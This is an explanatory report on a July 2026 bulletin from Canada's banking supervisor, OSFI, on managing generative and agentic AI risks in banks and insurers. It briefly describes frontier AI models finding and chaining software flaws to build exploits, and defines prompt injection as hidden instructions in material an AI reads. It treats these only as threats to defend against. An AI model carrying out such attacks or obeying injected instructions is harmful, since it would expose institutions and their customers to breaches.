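# OSFI's July 2026 Bulletin on Generative and Agentic AI in Canadian Financial Institutions

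## OSFI, the institutions it supervises and the AI systems the bulletin covers

On July 13, 2026, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal agency that supervises Canada's banks and insurers, published a bulletin titled *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Generative AI produces content such as text, code or images. Agentic AI plans and carries out actions through tools and other systems, with limited human direction. The bulletin covers how both can affect a financial firm's technology, cyber security and ability to keep working when something fails.

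The bulletin is short and advisory. Under each of six themes, OSFI describes some risks and lists "sound practices" that institutions "can consider", most of them tied to expectations in its existing guidelines. It makes no new rules and bans no kind of AI. The bulletin is also narrower than a general code for AI in finance, and does not address, for example, biased lending decisions or a customer's right to an explanation. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, calls the bulletin "an AI-tinted lens on existing OSFI guidelines", which seems right. Canada has no AI-specific law, as the firm also notes, so a bank that wants to know OSFI's views on AI agents must rely mostly on documents like this one.

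### Whom OSFI supervises, and to what end

OSFI is an independent agency of the Government of Canada and reports to Parliament through the Minister of Finance. It oversees more than 400 financial institutions and 1,200 private pension plans. The bulletin is for the financial institutions, which include all banks operating in Canada, the branches of foreign banks, federal trust and loan companies, life insurers, property and casualty insurers, and fraternal benefit societies, which are membership organisations that provide insurance. According to the IMF's *Canada Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025), six banks hold 94 percent of all bank assets, and three insurers have around 85 percent of the life insurance market. Those nine firms' use of AI therefore matters more to the financial system than that of most other institutions.

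OSFI does not supervise a good deal of Canadian finance. Ottawa has jurisdiction over banks, but provinces can incorporate and regulate their own insurers, trust companies and credit unions, as OSFI explained in a 2021 briefing binder for its incoming head. Credit unions, which are deposit-taking cooperatives owned by their members, can be provincially or federally regulated, according to *Provincial deposit insurance*, a page from their trade association, CCUA. Provincial authorities also regulate securities markets and the dealers who trade on them. The largest lender outside OSFI's supervision is Desjardins Group, a cooperative supervised by Québec's Autorité des marchés financiers and big enough for the IMF to list it beside the six banks as systemically important. The mortgage department of a Desjardins credit union may well use the same AI products as Royal Bank of Canada's, but the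 July bulletin comes from Royal Bank's supervisor, not its own.

OSFI is a prudential supervisor, which means it aims to keep financial firms solvent, well run and able to honour their promises to depositors and policyholders. OSFI's *Partners and counterparts* describes the agency's role as determining whether institutions "are in sound financial condition". The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada looks at how banks treat their customers, and FINTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit, supervises their defences against money laundering. The heads of these agencies sit with the central bank, the finance department and the deposit insurer on a committee that OSFI's Superintendent chairs. This division of labour partly explains why OSFI left biased lending out of the bulletin. If an AI system gives one borrower a wrong answer, a prudential supervisor is mainly interested in the weakness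 behind the error and whether that weakness could cause large losses, a breach or an outage.

Besides overseeing institutions' financial soundness, OSFI must ensure that they protect themselves against threats to their integrity and security, including foreign interference, and it must act early when problems arise. A cyber attack on a bank can therefore concern OSFI long before it causes a financial loss. OSFI must also give "due regard" to institutions' need to compete and take reasonable risks, and it does not manage the institutions itself. This helps explain why OSFI encourages some uses of AI in the July bulletin and warns about others. Balu (2026) reports in *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos* that OSFI told Reuters it takes a "technology-neutral, risk-focused approach" and is concerned with how institutions govern and manage a technology's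 risks.

OSFI recovers more than 99 percent of its expenses, mainly through charges on the institutions and pension plans it supervises, according to *Chapter 1* of its 2024–25 annual report. The Minister of Finance still has to approve its budget, and the IMF warned that this could undermine OSFI's autonomy and leave it short of resources. The IMF also wanted Parliament to name the safety and soundness of banks more explicitly as OSFI's primary objective. It added that, apart from the budget constraints, the legal gaps had generally not affected bank supervision in recent years.

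### The guidelines behind the bulletin

OSFI regulates by publishing guidance on how institutions should operate. It supervises by reviewing their financial data, meeting their managers and assessing their risks, and it can require them to correct problems. Institutions can learn from OSFI's guidelines what their supervisors will look for. Four of these guidelines are relevant here.

- B-13 is OSFI's *Technology and Cyber Risk Management*, on the risk of financial loss or damaged reputation when technology fails, falls short or comes under attack. It has three parts: governance, technology operations and resilience, and cyber security.
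- B-10, *Third-Party Risk Management*, concerns the risks that come with relying on outside suppliers, including whether a supplier can keep operating through a disruption. A bank that rents a language model from an AI company takes on a risk of this kind, and so does one that buys ordinary software with such a model inside it.
- E-21, *Operational Risk Management and Resilience*, concerns failures in an institution's processes, people and systems, and its ability to keep critical operations going through them. In the July bulletin OSFI draws on it for the case in which an AI system fails and takes a critical operation down with it.
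- E-23, *Model Risk Management*, covers the harm that can follow from the design, development, implementation or use of a model, from traditional actuarial models to AI and machine learning. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, it comes into effect in May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions but not for pension plans.

The July 2026 bulletin relies mostly on Guideline B-13, which predates ChatGPT by four months. OSFI dates the guideline July 2022 in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its April bulletin on the cyber threat from the most capable AI models. B-13 can cover AI because it defines a "technology asset" as anything tangible or intangible, including software and data, that needs protection and supports technology services. The July bulletin suggests that institutions treat models, data, tools and agents as controlled technology assets. Once a bank does so,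 expectations that OSFI wrote for servers and databases also apply to an AI agent. The bank should list the agent in its inventory and record its configuration. It should test, approve and document changes to the agent before they go live, and the same person should not both develop and authorise a change.

OSFI cites every B-13 principle from 1 to 17 across the six themes except principle 10, which covers detecting, logging and resolving technology incidents. The omission is probably an oversight, because one of the bulletin's practices is to develop and test response plans for AI incidents.

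E-23 is less closely connected to the bulletin. OSFI says its sound practices align with B-13, E-21 and B-10, and mentions E-23 only as a place to find expectations on model risk. That is understandable, since E-23 does not take effect until 2027. The change will still be large for some firms. The earlier version applied only to deposit-taking institutions and addressed traditional models, according to Mondaq's *OSFI's Q3 Quarterly Release*, so insurers will come under the guideline for the first time. The guidelines also overlap. The law firm BLG (2025) advises institutions to include models and data from outside suppliers in their model risk policies, as B-10 requires, and warns that many AI vendors may not yet be able to supply the validation and reporting those policies call for. Institutions then have to make up the difference through their own oversight and the contract.

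### Three kinds of AI in one mortgage department

OSFI's July bulletin opens by describing generative AI as technology that "enables content creation" and agentic AI as technology that "introduces autonomous reasoning and execution". Financial authorities already commonly used the two terms together. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises G7 finance ministers and central bank governors, had named them separately a year earlier. A third term, frontier AI, refers to the most capable models available at a given time.

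Suppose an employee asks a generative model to draft a mortgage renewal letter, and the model returns a fluent letter with an interest rate that appears nowhere in the customer's file. OSFI calls such output "hallucinated" and links it particularly to ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete underlying data. The wrong rate does no harm until somebody sends the letter, and a careful employee will catch it. Leaked data is harder to catch in time, because if the employee pastes the customer's income and debts into a public chatbot to get a better draft, that information leaves the bank before the draft appears.

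Now suppose the bank gives the renewal to an AI agent. The agent collects the customer's pay slips and property appraisal, reads the income from them and enters the new figure in the customer's file. According to EFR (2026), a European association of large banks and insurers, such systems are distinctive because they plan tasks, use tools, interact with other agents, retain context and execute decisions in operational systems. In most current agents, a generative model writes the next step, such as a command to open a document. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model then writes the following step. An agent can therefore make every mistake a generative model can, and then act on it. If it misreads the income, it enters the wrong figure in the file, and that figure is used to calculate what the customer can afford. OSFI calls this "unvalidated downstream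 actions". The agent also needs permission to open and change the bank's records, which the letter-writing model did not, and anyone who gains control of the agent gains that permission too.

In this example, an attacker uses a frontier model to search for software flaws in the website where customers upload their mortgage documents. OSFI's April bulletin gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example of a model that can find weaknesses, chain them and generate working exploits "at machine speed". Chaining means combining several flaws, each of which may be minor alone, into one successful attack. The ESRB (2026), the EU's board for system-wide financial risk, likewise described frontier models in a June warning as highly capable in cyber security and able to conduct cyber attacks. A bank that has never bought an AI product faces this risk as much as any other. A bank can restrict its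 own employees and agents but not an attacker's model, so its defence depends on the state of its software and how fast it can repair it.

"Generative" and "agentic" describe what a system does, while "frontier" describes how capable it is compared with others at the time, so one model could write a letter, run an agent and attack a website. OSFI treats frontier AI as a useful tool as well as a threat, and in July it suggested that institutions use advanced frontier models themselves to speed up software repairs. McCarthy Tétrault points out that the term is hard to use in practice because the frontier keeps moving, and last year's leading models remain powerful after newer ones overtake them. A bank that watched only the latest releases would miss most of the systems available to attackers. OSFI (2026) still uses the term, and on October 8 announced its semi-annual risk outlook as an update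 "focused on frontier AI".

Credit-scoring models, a common kind of AI in mortgage departments, fit none of these labels. They estimate how likely a borrower is to default, but they don't write text or take actions, and banks relied on them long before chatbots. The 2024 *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report* uses "AI" for a broad range of machine learning algorithms and systems, which includes many scoring models. The July bulletin has a narrower title, and E-23 suits credit scoring better. The boundary is not strict, though, because OSFI words many of the bulletin's practices for "AI systems" or "AI models" in general. Its advice to test models under both normal and stressed conditions, for example, suits a scoring model at least as well as a chatbot.

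### The six themes

The bulletin contains 33 bulleted practices. Their number under each theme is a poor guide to how much OSFI suggests. Agent access has only three, for instance, but the first of them alone combines separate identities for agents, minimal access, narrowly drawn permissions and credentials that soon expire. The themes, in OSFI's order, are:

- Governance: senior managers' understanding of AI, clear ownership of each system, and limits on what it may do alone (six practices).
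- Information and decision integrity: reliable and confidential data, and a person who is accountable for important decisions (six).
- Software development and change: checks on AI-written code before it goes live, and control over changes to models, data and tools (eight).
- Agent autonomy and access: the identity, permissions and tools of each agent, and a log of what it does (three).
- Cyber security operations: preparation for attacks that use or target AI, and the use of AI in defence (five).
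- Resilience and third parties: dependence on AI suppliers, and ways to carry on when an AI service fails (five).

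## How the bulletin came about

OSFI had been asking institutions about their use of AI for years before it published the July bulletin, and several practices in the bulletin resemble advice from an industry forum that OSFI helped run in 2025. OSFI prepared its April bulletin on frontier AI more quickly, emailing it to institutions less than three weeks after Canada's largest banks met to discuss a new model from the AI company Anthropic. The public seems to have learned of that email only in July.

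### What OSFI knew about AI use

In December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, OSFI and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) sent institutions a voluntary questionnaire on AI and quantum computing. They published the results in September 2024. About 30 percent of institutions used AI in 2019, when OSFI had last surveyed them, and about 50 percent used it in 2023. About 70 percent expected to use it by 2026, and 75 percent of respondents planned to invest in it over the next three years.

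These figures are only a rough guide. OSFI and FCAC did not say how many institutions replied, and firms with AI projects may have been more willing to answer than firms without them. The figures also include older kinds of machine learning and give a small trust company the same weight as Royal Bank.

Newer Canadian figures are hard to find. The 2025 forum's final report puts the use of AI at work in financial services at 72 percent, but that figure is global. A July 2026 Reuters report, carried in full by GDN Online, gives better evidence of the current position in Canada. All six of the largest banks had disclosed AI projects, and three had set out plans to earn money from their investments. Those six hold 94 percent of bank assets, so firms that use AI now account for nearly all of Canadian banking, measured by assets rather than by number of institutions.

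In 2023, most respondents, especially smaller institutions, were still building generative AI prototypes, often with outside products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Older kinds of AI were more established. About a quarter of insurers listed underwriting or claims management among their main uses, and many banks listed fraud detection.

In 2024, OSFI and FCAC anticipated part of the trouble that followed. They warned that generative AI could shorten the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack on it, and that cheaper attacks might make small institutions more attractive targets. They said much less about AI agents, noting that technology companies were investing heavily in them and that customers' agents might one day move deposits between banks in search of better interest rates. By July 2026, OSFI was writing about agents that work inside banks, with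 access to their systems.

Respondents also asked for clearer and more consistent rules. Before committing fully to AI, many were waiting for the final version of Guideline E-23 and for a proposed federal AI law, which Parliament never passed. The 2024 report did not give them those rules. OSFI and FCAC listed some helpful practices in it but said these were "not meant to serve as guidance".

### The 2025 workshops

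OSFI first brought the industry together on AI in 2022, at the Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence, which it ran with the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto research body. The forum produced four principles for responsible AI use, called EDGE: explainability, data, governance and ethics. Institutions liked them, but OSFI and FCAC conceded in 2024 that the principles "may not have sufficiently addressed difficult practical challenges and trade-offs". The two agencies promised a second forum with more specific advice.

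That second forum, FIFAI II, held four workshops between May and November 2025 on security and cyber security, financial crime, financial stability, and consumer protection. More than 170 people from banks, insurers, universities, consumer groups and government took part. The first workshop is the most relevant here because both the April and July bulletins link to its report.

Fifty-six experts attended the event on May 28, 2025, and OSFI's *FIFAI II* report on it includes a poll of them. When asked about the main internal obstacles to managing AI's security risks, 60 percent named the speed at which AI was outpacing risk management, and 56 percent named the vetting of outside suppliers. When asked about the most acute threats, 71 percent chose social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access or money. Only 33 percent chose AI-powered attacks on software vulnerabilities, the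 threat that led OSFI to write to the whole industry eleven months later. The poll was small and the participants were not a representative sample, but Canadian regulators had gathered them for their knowledge of the subject.

OSFI published the forum's final *FIFAI II* report on March 23, 2026. It contains a framework called AGILE, which stands for awareness, guardrails, innovation, learning and ecosystem resiliency. Awareness includes educating boards and adding AI to stress tests. Guardrails are controls on data, suppliers and important decisions. Under innovation, participants urged firms to adopt an "AI growth mindset", and one said that "the biggest risk is not doing enough". Learning means training staff and customers. Ecosystem resiliency covers defences that firms and regulators have to build together, such as faster sharing of threat information.

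Much of the July bulletin's advice on agents had already appeared in AGILE. Forum participants suggested that firms define where an agent needs human approval and where it can safely act alone, and give each agent a distinct "digital identity" so that its actions can be traced. In July, OSFI suggested "approval checkpoints" and "unique non-human identities". The forum also advised firms to map their suppliers' suppliers to find hidden points of failure, and OSFI later suggested mapping AI dependencies to critical operations. However, the July bulletin promotes growth much less than AGILE does, and it does not mention training customers.

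The forum had also considered what regulators should do. According to Fasken's *Adopting AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's summary, one of the framework's immediate priorities was to begin clarifying how existing rules apply to AI. Participants had described a patchwork of 14 jurisdictions and little AI-specific guidance, which could make firms reluctant to invest. The July bulletin responds fairly directly to that priority by referring to B-13 and other guidelines. It also changed the standing of the advice. The final report opens with a disclaimer that it reflects individual participants' views and is not guidance from any regulator, whereas OSFI issued the July practices in its own name.

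### April 2026

About two weeks after the final report, regulators and banks had a more pressing concern in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was holding back from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The U.S. Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. The Bank of Canada and the country's major banks met to discuss it on April 10, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026).

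They met through the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, a partnership led by the Bank of Canada that runs crisis simulations and coordinates the industry's response to serious operational incidents. A week later the Bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, said that financial systems around the world needed to "come to grips" with AI risks, according to CFJC Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos shows need to ‘come to grips’ with AI risks* (2026).

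On April 14, OSFI released its annual risk outlook, which listed the key risks as mortgage and other property lending, financial firms outside the banking system, and liquidity and funding. AI was not among them, though this may mean little because such a document takes months to prepare. By October, frontier AI was the focus of OSFI's follow-up outlook, and OSFI was considering new minimum standards for banks (Chouiekh, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*).

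On April 29 OSFI emailed chief technology officers, chief information security officers and chief risk officers at banks, insurers and other institutions. It told them that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", meaning that institutions would have less time to repair a flaw before somebody exploited it. OSFI also wrote that "this bulletin is grounded in our existing guidance" and set out sound practices. Stanciuc (2026) remarks in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that regulators do not usually name products. Many recipients had probably never used Mythos. The Canadian government said it had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations, but Reuters could not establish whether any Canadian bank had access.

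### Was the April bulletin public in April?

The bulletin OSFI meant in the email is very probably *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which is dated April and is now on OSFI's website. OSFI used the phrase "this bulletin" in the email, and the bulletin opens with nearly the same sentence about compressed time and gives the same example. But the date alone does not show when OSFI posted the bulletin, and the other evidence suggests that the public could not read it in April.

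Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request, and officials had redacted parts of it, which suggests that the redacted text was not available online. On July 14 Stanciuc still described OSFI's recommendations as "partly hidden". In the July bulletin, OSFI wrote that it had "raised awareness" of frontier AI earlier in the year, but it did not name the April bulletin or include it among the nine related links.

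Law firms that track OSFI's publications also seem to have missed the bulletin. BLG's *Federal Financial Institutions Legislative and Regulatory Reporter* (2026) lists three OSFI items for April, including a notice about changes to insurers' reporting forms, but no bulletin on AI. BLG's lists for May and June don't include it either. A firm that listed changes to reporting forms would probably have listed a warning to the whole industry about AI.

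This evidence is not conclusive, because journalists and lawyers can overlook a web page. OSFI most likely sent the bulletin privately on April 29 and posted it some time after the Reuters story, under its original date. If so, institutions had the advice about eleven weeks before the public knew it existed. The April text contains no secrets about weaknesses in banks' defences that would be a reason to tell banks first. The practices it recommends, such as faster software repairs and stronger login checks, closely resemble advice that the government's cyber security agency gave to every organisation in the country.

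### From the email to the July bulletin

On June 4, OSFI told a Senate committee that "cyber threats fueled by artificial intelligence" were adding to global financial risk, according to its *Opening remarks to the Standing Senate Committee on Banking* (2026). On June 10, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across major economies, opened a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. OSFI used the same term in July, but it had already used it in April, before the consultation opened.

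In the week before Monday, July 13, Reuters sent OSFI questions about the email. OSFI posted the bulletin on generative and agentic AI that Monday, and Reuters published its story about the email the same day.

Reuters reported that OSFI published the bulletin after a reporter's questions, but did not say that the questions prompted it. There are signs that a second bulletin was coming anyway. In April OSFI had promised institutions that it would "share additional information as it becomes available", and the forum had asked for this sort of clarification in March. The July bulletin also covers a different subject from the email, and its 33 practices, matched to numbered principles in several guidelines, would be a lot to write and approve in a week. The questions could still have affected the date, since OSFI may have had a finished text and decided to release it then.

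### How the two bulletins differ

The two bulletins have the same subtitle and rely on the same three guidelines (B-13, B-10 and E-21), but their main concerns differ.

| | April bulletin | July bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Attackers who use frontier AI | Institutions' own use of generative and agentic AI |
| AI model given as an example | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Practices | 17, under four themes | 33, under six themes |
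| Likely causes of an outage | Fast attacks, or constant software repairs | Failure of an AI system or service |
| Concern about suppliers | They may struggle to keep services running while they repair flaws | Institutions may depend on too few of them, or not know that they use AI |

In the mortgage department described earlier, the April bulletin applies mostly to the website where customers upload their documents. An attacker may use an AI model to find a flaw in the site, so the bank should know what software the site uses, fix flaws quickly and isolate the site from more important systems if a fix has to wait. The July bulletin applies mostly to the agent that reads the documents and changes the customer's file. The bank should limit what the agent can open, record what it does and require a person's approval for important steps. Almost all of the April bulletin would still apply to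 a bank that used no AI, but much of the July one would not.

OSFI's April and July advice overlaps in some areas. In April OSFI had already suggested human oversight of high-impact decisions and limits on what AI systems may do by themselves, and one of the July bulletin's six themes is cyber security. Both times, OSFI encouraged institutions to use AI in their own defence. The July advice is more specific to the technology. For instance, it covers prompt injection, which the April advice does not mention. In this attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

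OSFI also softened its wording. In April it wrote that "we expect institutions to ensure" that their governance can deal with emerging threats. In the matching July passage, it wrote that institutions "can assess" whether their governance is adequate.

The July bulletin names no model, which fits its subject. Advice on permissions and approvals applies to an agent whichever company built its model, and naming the leading product would have dated the bulletin quickly. An example is more useful in a warning about attackers, because executives could look up what Mythos had done.

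### A Cyber Centre document mistaken for OSFI's

A third document, ITSAP.10.050, is guidance on frontier AI from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of Canada's electronic intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment. In its commentary on the July bulletin, McCarthy Tétrault mistakenly wrote that OSFI had published the document in May 2026, and quoted from it as OSFI's advice. The centre calls it "the Cyber Centre's publication" in its *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*. OSFI also lists it under the centre's name, with the date April 2026, among the links in its own April bulletin.

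The mistake is understandable, because the Cyber Centre's document and OSFI's April bulletin have the same main title, appeared at about the same time and both use Mythos as an example. But the Cyber Centre advises organisations of every kind and does not supervise banks. ITSAP.10.050 recommends that organisations accept more risk in testing software patches and spend less time testing them before installation. OSFI was more cautious in April, saying that institutions can "streamline" their testing and enable it to go faster. A bank that mistook the centre's advice for OSFI's might think its supervisor had approved of less testing. The law firm also told institutions to read the "Frontier AI Guidance" alongside the July bulletin, and anyone who followed the firm's description would have found the Cyber Centre's document and missed OSFI's.

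## What "sound practices" oblige an institution to do

An institution does not break the law merely by ignoring one of the 33 practices in the July bulletin, and OSFI attaches no penalty to leaving them out. But OSFI links the practices to guidelines it expects institutions to follow, and it has legal powers over an institution that falls well short. Readers disagree about how much weight the bulletin carries. McCarthy Tétrault treats it as an aid to applying existing guidelines, while FundMore, which makes software for lenders, has called it a checklist.

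### From statutes to suggestions

A statute or regulation binds every institution it covers, while a formal direction binds only one. A guideline sets out what OSFI expects, and a sound practice is a suggestion.

The financial statutes can apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, banks must take precautions to protect their records, and Canada's *Administrative Monetary Penalties (OSFI) Regulations* (2005) classify a failure to do so as a "very serious" violation. If an AI agent processing mortgages overwrote thousands of customers' incomes and the bank had no safeguards against that, the bank might have broken the law, regardless of what OSFI had written about AI.

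Under section 645 of the Government of Canada's *Bank Act* (2026), the Superintendent may direct a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" and to remedy the situation. If a bank lacks adequate policies to protect its integrity or security, or does not follow the policies it has, the Superintendent may order "any measures" that seem necessary. The bank normally gets a chance to respond first. If the delay might harm the public interest, the Superintendent can issue a temporary direction for up to 15 days, which continues if the bank does not object or its objections fail. Because these powers depend on the Superintendent's "opinion", a direction could require a particular bank to do what the July bulletin suggests, such as giving each AI agent its own identity.

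"Although Guidelines are not laws, institutions are expected to follow them", according to OSFI's *Guidelines and regulatory notices*, and an institution that ignores one "may face increased scrutiny". OSFI usually words these expectations with "should". Under Principle 5 of B-13, for instance, institutions "should maintain an updated inventory of all technology assets". OSFI also leaves room for judgment in B-13, stating that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach" and qualifying several expectations with "where feasible".

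In the July bulletin, OSFI typically writes that "institutions can consider the following risk control and mitigation measures". It does not use "should" or "must" in the main text. Even a strict item such as "prohibit sensitive data use in public or unapproved AI tools" is among the measures that institutions "can consider".

OSFI could have issued a regulatory notice, which is a stronger document than a bulletin. A notice sets "clear expectations" until OSFI withdraws it or turns it into a guideline, and OSFI can issue one without consultation when a risk such as a cyber threat appears quickly. A notice would have suited the subject well, so OSFI's choice of a bulletin is good evidence that it did not mean the 33 practices as expectations.

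Besides the "we expect" on governance, OSFI used firmer wording about other controls in April than in July. In April, it wrote that institutions "should consider whether key controls continue to operate effectively" and "should evaluate key controls" for detecting and responding to attacks. In July, it wrote that institutions "can assess" their access controls and "can ensure" that their controls on software development match the risk. The practical difference is probably small, because OSFI attached all three firmer April sentences to principles in B-13 or E-21 that have not changed. It also introduced April's 17 practices with "can consider", as it did in July.

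### The principles behind each theme

The guidelines carry more weight than the bulletin, so an institution needs to know which expectations OSFI links to each group of practices. OSFI cites B-13's numbered principles by theme.

| Theme in the July bulletin | B-13 principles cited | What those principles cover | Other guidelines mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1–3 | Senior officers' responsibilities, technology strategy, risk framework | Corporate Governance |
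| Information and decision integrity | 3, 4, 5, 14, 15 | Risk framework, system architecture, asset inventory, finding weaknesses, preventive controls | E-23 |
| Software development and change | 6–9 | Projects, system development, change management, software patches | None |
| Agent autonomy and access | 5, 8, 14–16 | Asset inventory, change management, finding weaknesses, preventive controls, detection | None |
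| Cyber security operations | 14–17 | Finding weaknesses, preventive controls, detection, response to cyber incidents | None |
| Resilience and third parties | 11–13 | Service monitoring, disaster recovery, recovery testing | E-21; B-10 (outcomes 2–4) |

OSFI cites principles for whole themes rather than for individual practices, so a bank has to work out which expectation a particular practice is based on. For example, Principle 9 is about patches, but none of the eight practices under software development deals with them. The July bulletin also cites E-21 as a whole, whereas in April OSFI cited two numbered principles.

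OSFI leaves out only Principle 10, which covers technology incidents. Its details include setting early warning triggers, ranking incidents by their effect on the business, rehearsing the response and testing it with suppliers. They also include problem management, which means finding out why an incident happened and whether it belongs to a pattern.

Of the principles OSFI cites, Principle 17 is the closest, but it covers only cyber security incidents, and many AI failures will involve no attacker. If the mortgage agent misreads a new format of pay slip and enters wrong incomes for a week, the bank has a technology incident, and Principle 10 is the part of B-13 that fits it best. OSFI puts its suggested response plans for AI incidents under cyber security, where it cites Principles 14 to 17, so a bank that followed those references literally might prepare only for attacks. OSFI would still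 expect it to meet Principle 10, because a bulletin cannot remove an expectation from a guideline. In B-13, OSFI calls its expectations on managing incidents and problems "foundational" to the response to cyber incidents.

### How a guideline gains force through supervision

The Government of Canada's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions Act* (1985) includes among OSFI's objects promoting policies and procedures "designed to control and manage risk". Guidelines are OSFI's main way of describing such policies. The Act also directs OSFI to take or require corrective measures when an institution falls short.

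In practice, most of the pressure comes from routine supervision. Suppose OSFI reviews a large bank and finds that several AI agents use one employee's login, so nobody can tell which agent changed a mortgage file. Under Principle 15 of B-13, institutions should manage and monitor the accounts their systems use. The supervisors would probably record the weakness as a finding in a formal letter, and the bank would have to reply with a detailed action plan. According to its *Supervisory Framework*, OSFI explains the outcome it wants and generally lets the institution choose how to achieve it. The bank could therefore give each agent a separate identity or find another reliable way to trace the agents' actions.

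OSFI then tracks the repair, and the finding can affect the bank's rating. Every institution has an overall risk rating from 1 (minimal risk) to 8 (OSFI is ready to take control). All but the smallest institutions also receive ratings in four categories: business risk, financial resilience, operational resilience and risk governance. B-13, B-10 and E-21 fall under operational resilience. OSFI starts from the weakest category rather than an average, and departs from it only in exceptional circumstances, so a bank with ample capital could still get a poor overall rating because of its technology. This may change, since OSFI's *Summary report* on its review of the framework listed the "weakest link" approach as one of two areas for improvement.

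The overall rating determines how far OSFI intervenes. OSFI's *Guide to Intervention for Federally Regulated Deposit-Taking Institutions (DTI)* describes five stages:

| Overall rating | Stage | What OSFI typically does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 (normal) | Sends letters with findings and follows up on repairs |
| 5 | 1 (warning) | Adds a surcharge, monitors more closely and may call for an outside review |
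| 6 | 2 (material) | Prepares to use formal powers, such as directions or the removal of directors |
| 7 | 3 (serious) | Tightens restrictions and may put its own staff on site |
| 8 | 4 (take control) | May take control of the institution or seek to wind it up |

One badly controlled AI agent would rarely move a bank out of stage 0, which allows for "deficiencies or control weaknesses". Failing to fix the problem is more likely to do so. For example, OSFI may place an institution in stage 1 if it cannot show adequate policies against threats to its security and cannot remedy this in good time. At that stage the bank pays the surcharge, its chief executive and board receive a formal letter, and its deposit insurance premiums may rise. OSFI usually still relies on "moral suasion", or pressure without an order. At stage 2 it is more willing to give orders, and the guide mentions a direction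 to hire an outside expert after a poor response to a major disruption. OSFI does not have to follow the stages in order, and it can act sooner if a bank's trouble might spread.

### Fines

OSFI cannot fine an institution for ignoring the July bulletin, or even B-13. It can impose penalties only for violations listed in a schedule to the regulations. The schedule covers provisions of the financial statutes, and orders and agreements made under them, but no guidelines.

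The schedule classifies a breach of a direction against an unsafe or unsound practice as a "very serious" violation. So is a breach of a prudential agreement, which the Bank Act allows the Superintendent to make with a bank to improve the bank's soundness or security. Under the OSFI Act, the maximum penalty for a very serious violation is $500,000 for an institution and $100,000 for a person. Either can appeal to the Federal Court, and due diligence is a defence.

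The schedule seems to have a gap on cyber security. It lists ordinary directions against unsafe or unsound practices, but not ordinary directions about inadequate protection of a bank's integrity or security, although it lists temporary directions of both kinds. The government last amended the regulations in 2020, three years before OSFI gained its security mandate. OSFI could probably avoid the problem by treating a serious cyber weakness as an unsafe practice.

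OSFI's fines have been small. It collected $68,000 from institutions in the 2024 financial year (Brownell, 2025, *Bank regulator to issue fines for smaller violations*). In September 2025 OSFI said it would begin to issue penalties at "lower levels of negligence and harm" (Investment Executive, *OSFI takes tougher stance on fines, AI risk*), but the legal limits did not change. OSFI can fine an institution up to $500,000, while the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada can fine one up to $10 million, and OSFI will not publish the names of those it fines (Monas, 2026, *OSFI Releases Guide On Administrative Monetary Penalties*). A large bank has more reason to worry about its rating, and about its managers spending months answering supervisors, than about a $500,000 penalty.

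The bulletin could still affect the size of a fine. OSFI's *Guide to Administrative Monetary Penalties* lists "failing to consider any relevant instrument issued by OSFI" before the breach as a possible sign of negligence. The guide does not specify whether a bulletin counts as an instrument, but it might. If so, a bank that broke the rule on protecting records, and had never looked at the July bulletin, could be fined more than one that had read it and recorded why it chose different controls. So although a bank need not adopt the practices the bulletin says it "can consider", it would then be unwise not to consider them.

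### A lens or a checklist?

McCarthy Tétrault describes the bulletin as a lens on existing guidelines. This assumes that the guidelines already apply to AI and that institutions can meet them largely with the risk management they already have. The first assumption is plainly true of B-13 because it defines a technology asset broadly, and Principle 3 also covers the risks of "emerging threats and technologies". On the second, the firm tells institutions they "do not need to reinvent the wheel", though it adds that AI requires some tailored measures. OSFI's statement that the practices "complement existing expectations" and its policy of judging outcomes both support the second assumption.

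FundMore takes a stronger view in *OSFI's Agentic AI Bulletin Is a Checklist Disguised as Guidance* (2026). It concedes that "no new legal duty came into force", but predicts that examiners will turn the practices into questions and are "likely to treat these controls as expectations". Its main evidence is that OSFI wrote to institutions privately in April, so by July they had known for months what it wanted. FundMore also rewrites the practices in firmer language, changing "can consider" to "should" and calling manual fallbacks "non-optional".

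OSFI's documents provide some support for this. The *Supervisory Framework* places OSFI's expectations in "guidelines and other policy documents", a phrase broad enough to include a bulletin. OSFI also says in B-13 that institutions should read the guideline "in conjunction with other OSFI guidance, tools and supervisory communications". So OSFI expects a bank to read the July bulletin, even if it does not expect the bank to adopt everything in it. A supervisor reviewing an AI agent for the first time would very likely start from OSFI's only list of practices for agents.

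The argument from the April email is weaker. OSFI's April advice mostly concerned attackers and did not cover separate identities for agents or lists of approved tools, so institutions had not been hearing about those measures since spring. FundMore also cites no examiner or supervisory letter, and it sells software to the lenders it advises. Better evidence would be hard to get because OSFI's letters and ratings are confidential.

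FundMore may also overestimate how soon examiners will ask. The IMF's *Canada* (2025), a detailed assessment of the country's bank supervision, found OSFI's framework sound but said its supervision "could be more intrusive". The IMF wanted more frequent and deeper on-site reviews, including tests of whether banks' internal controls work. OSFI said it would consider this. Unless its reviews have changed substantially since then, many institutions could run an AI agent for a long time before a supervisor examined it closely.

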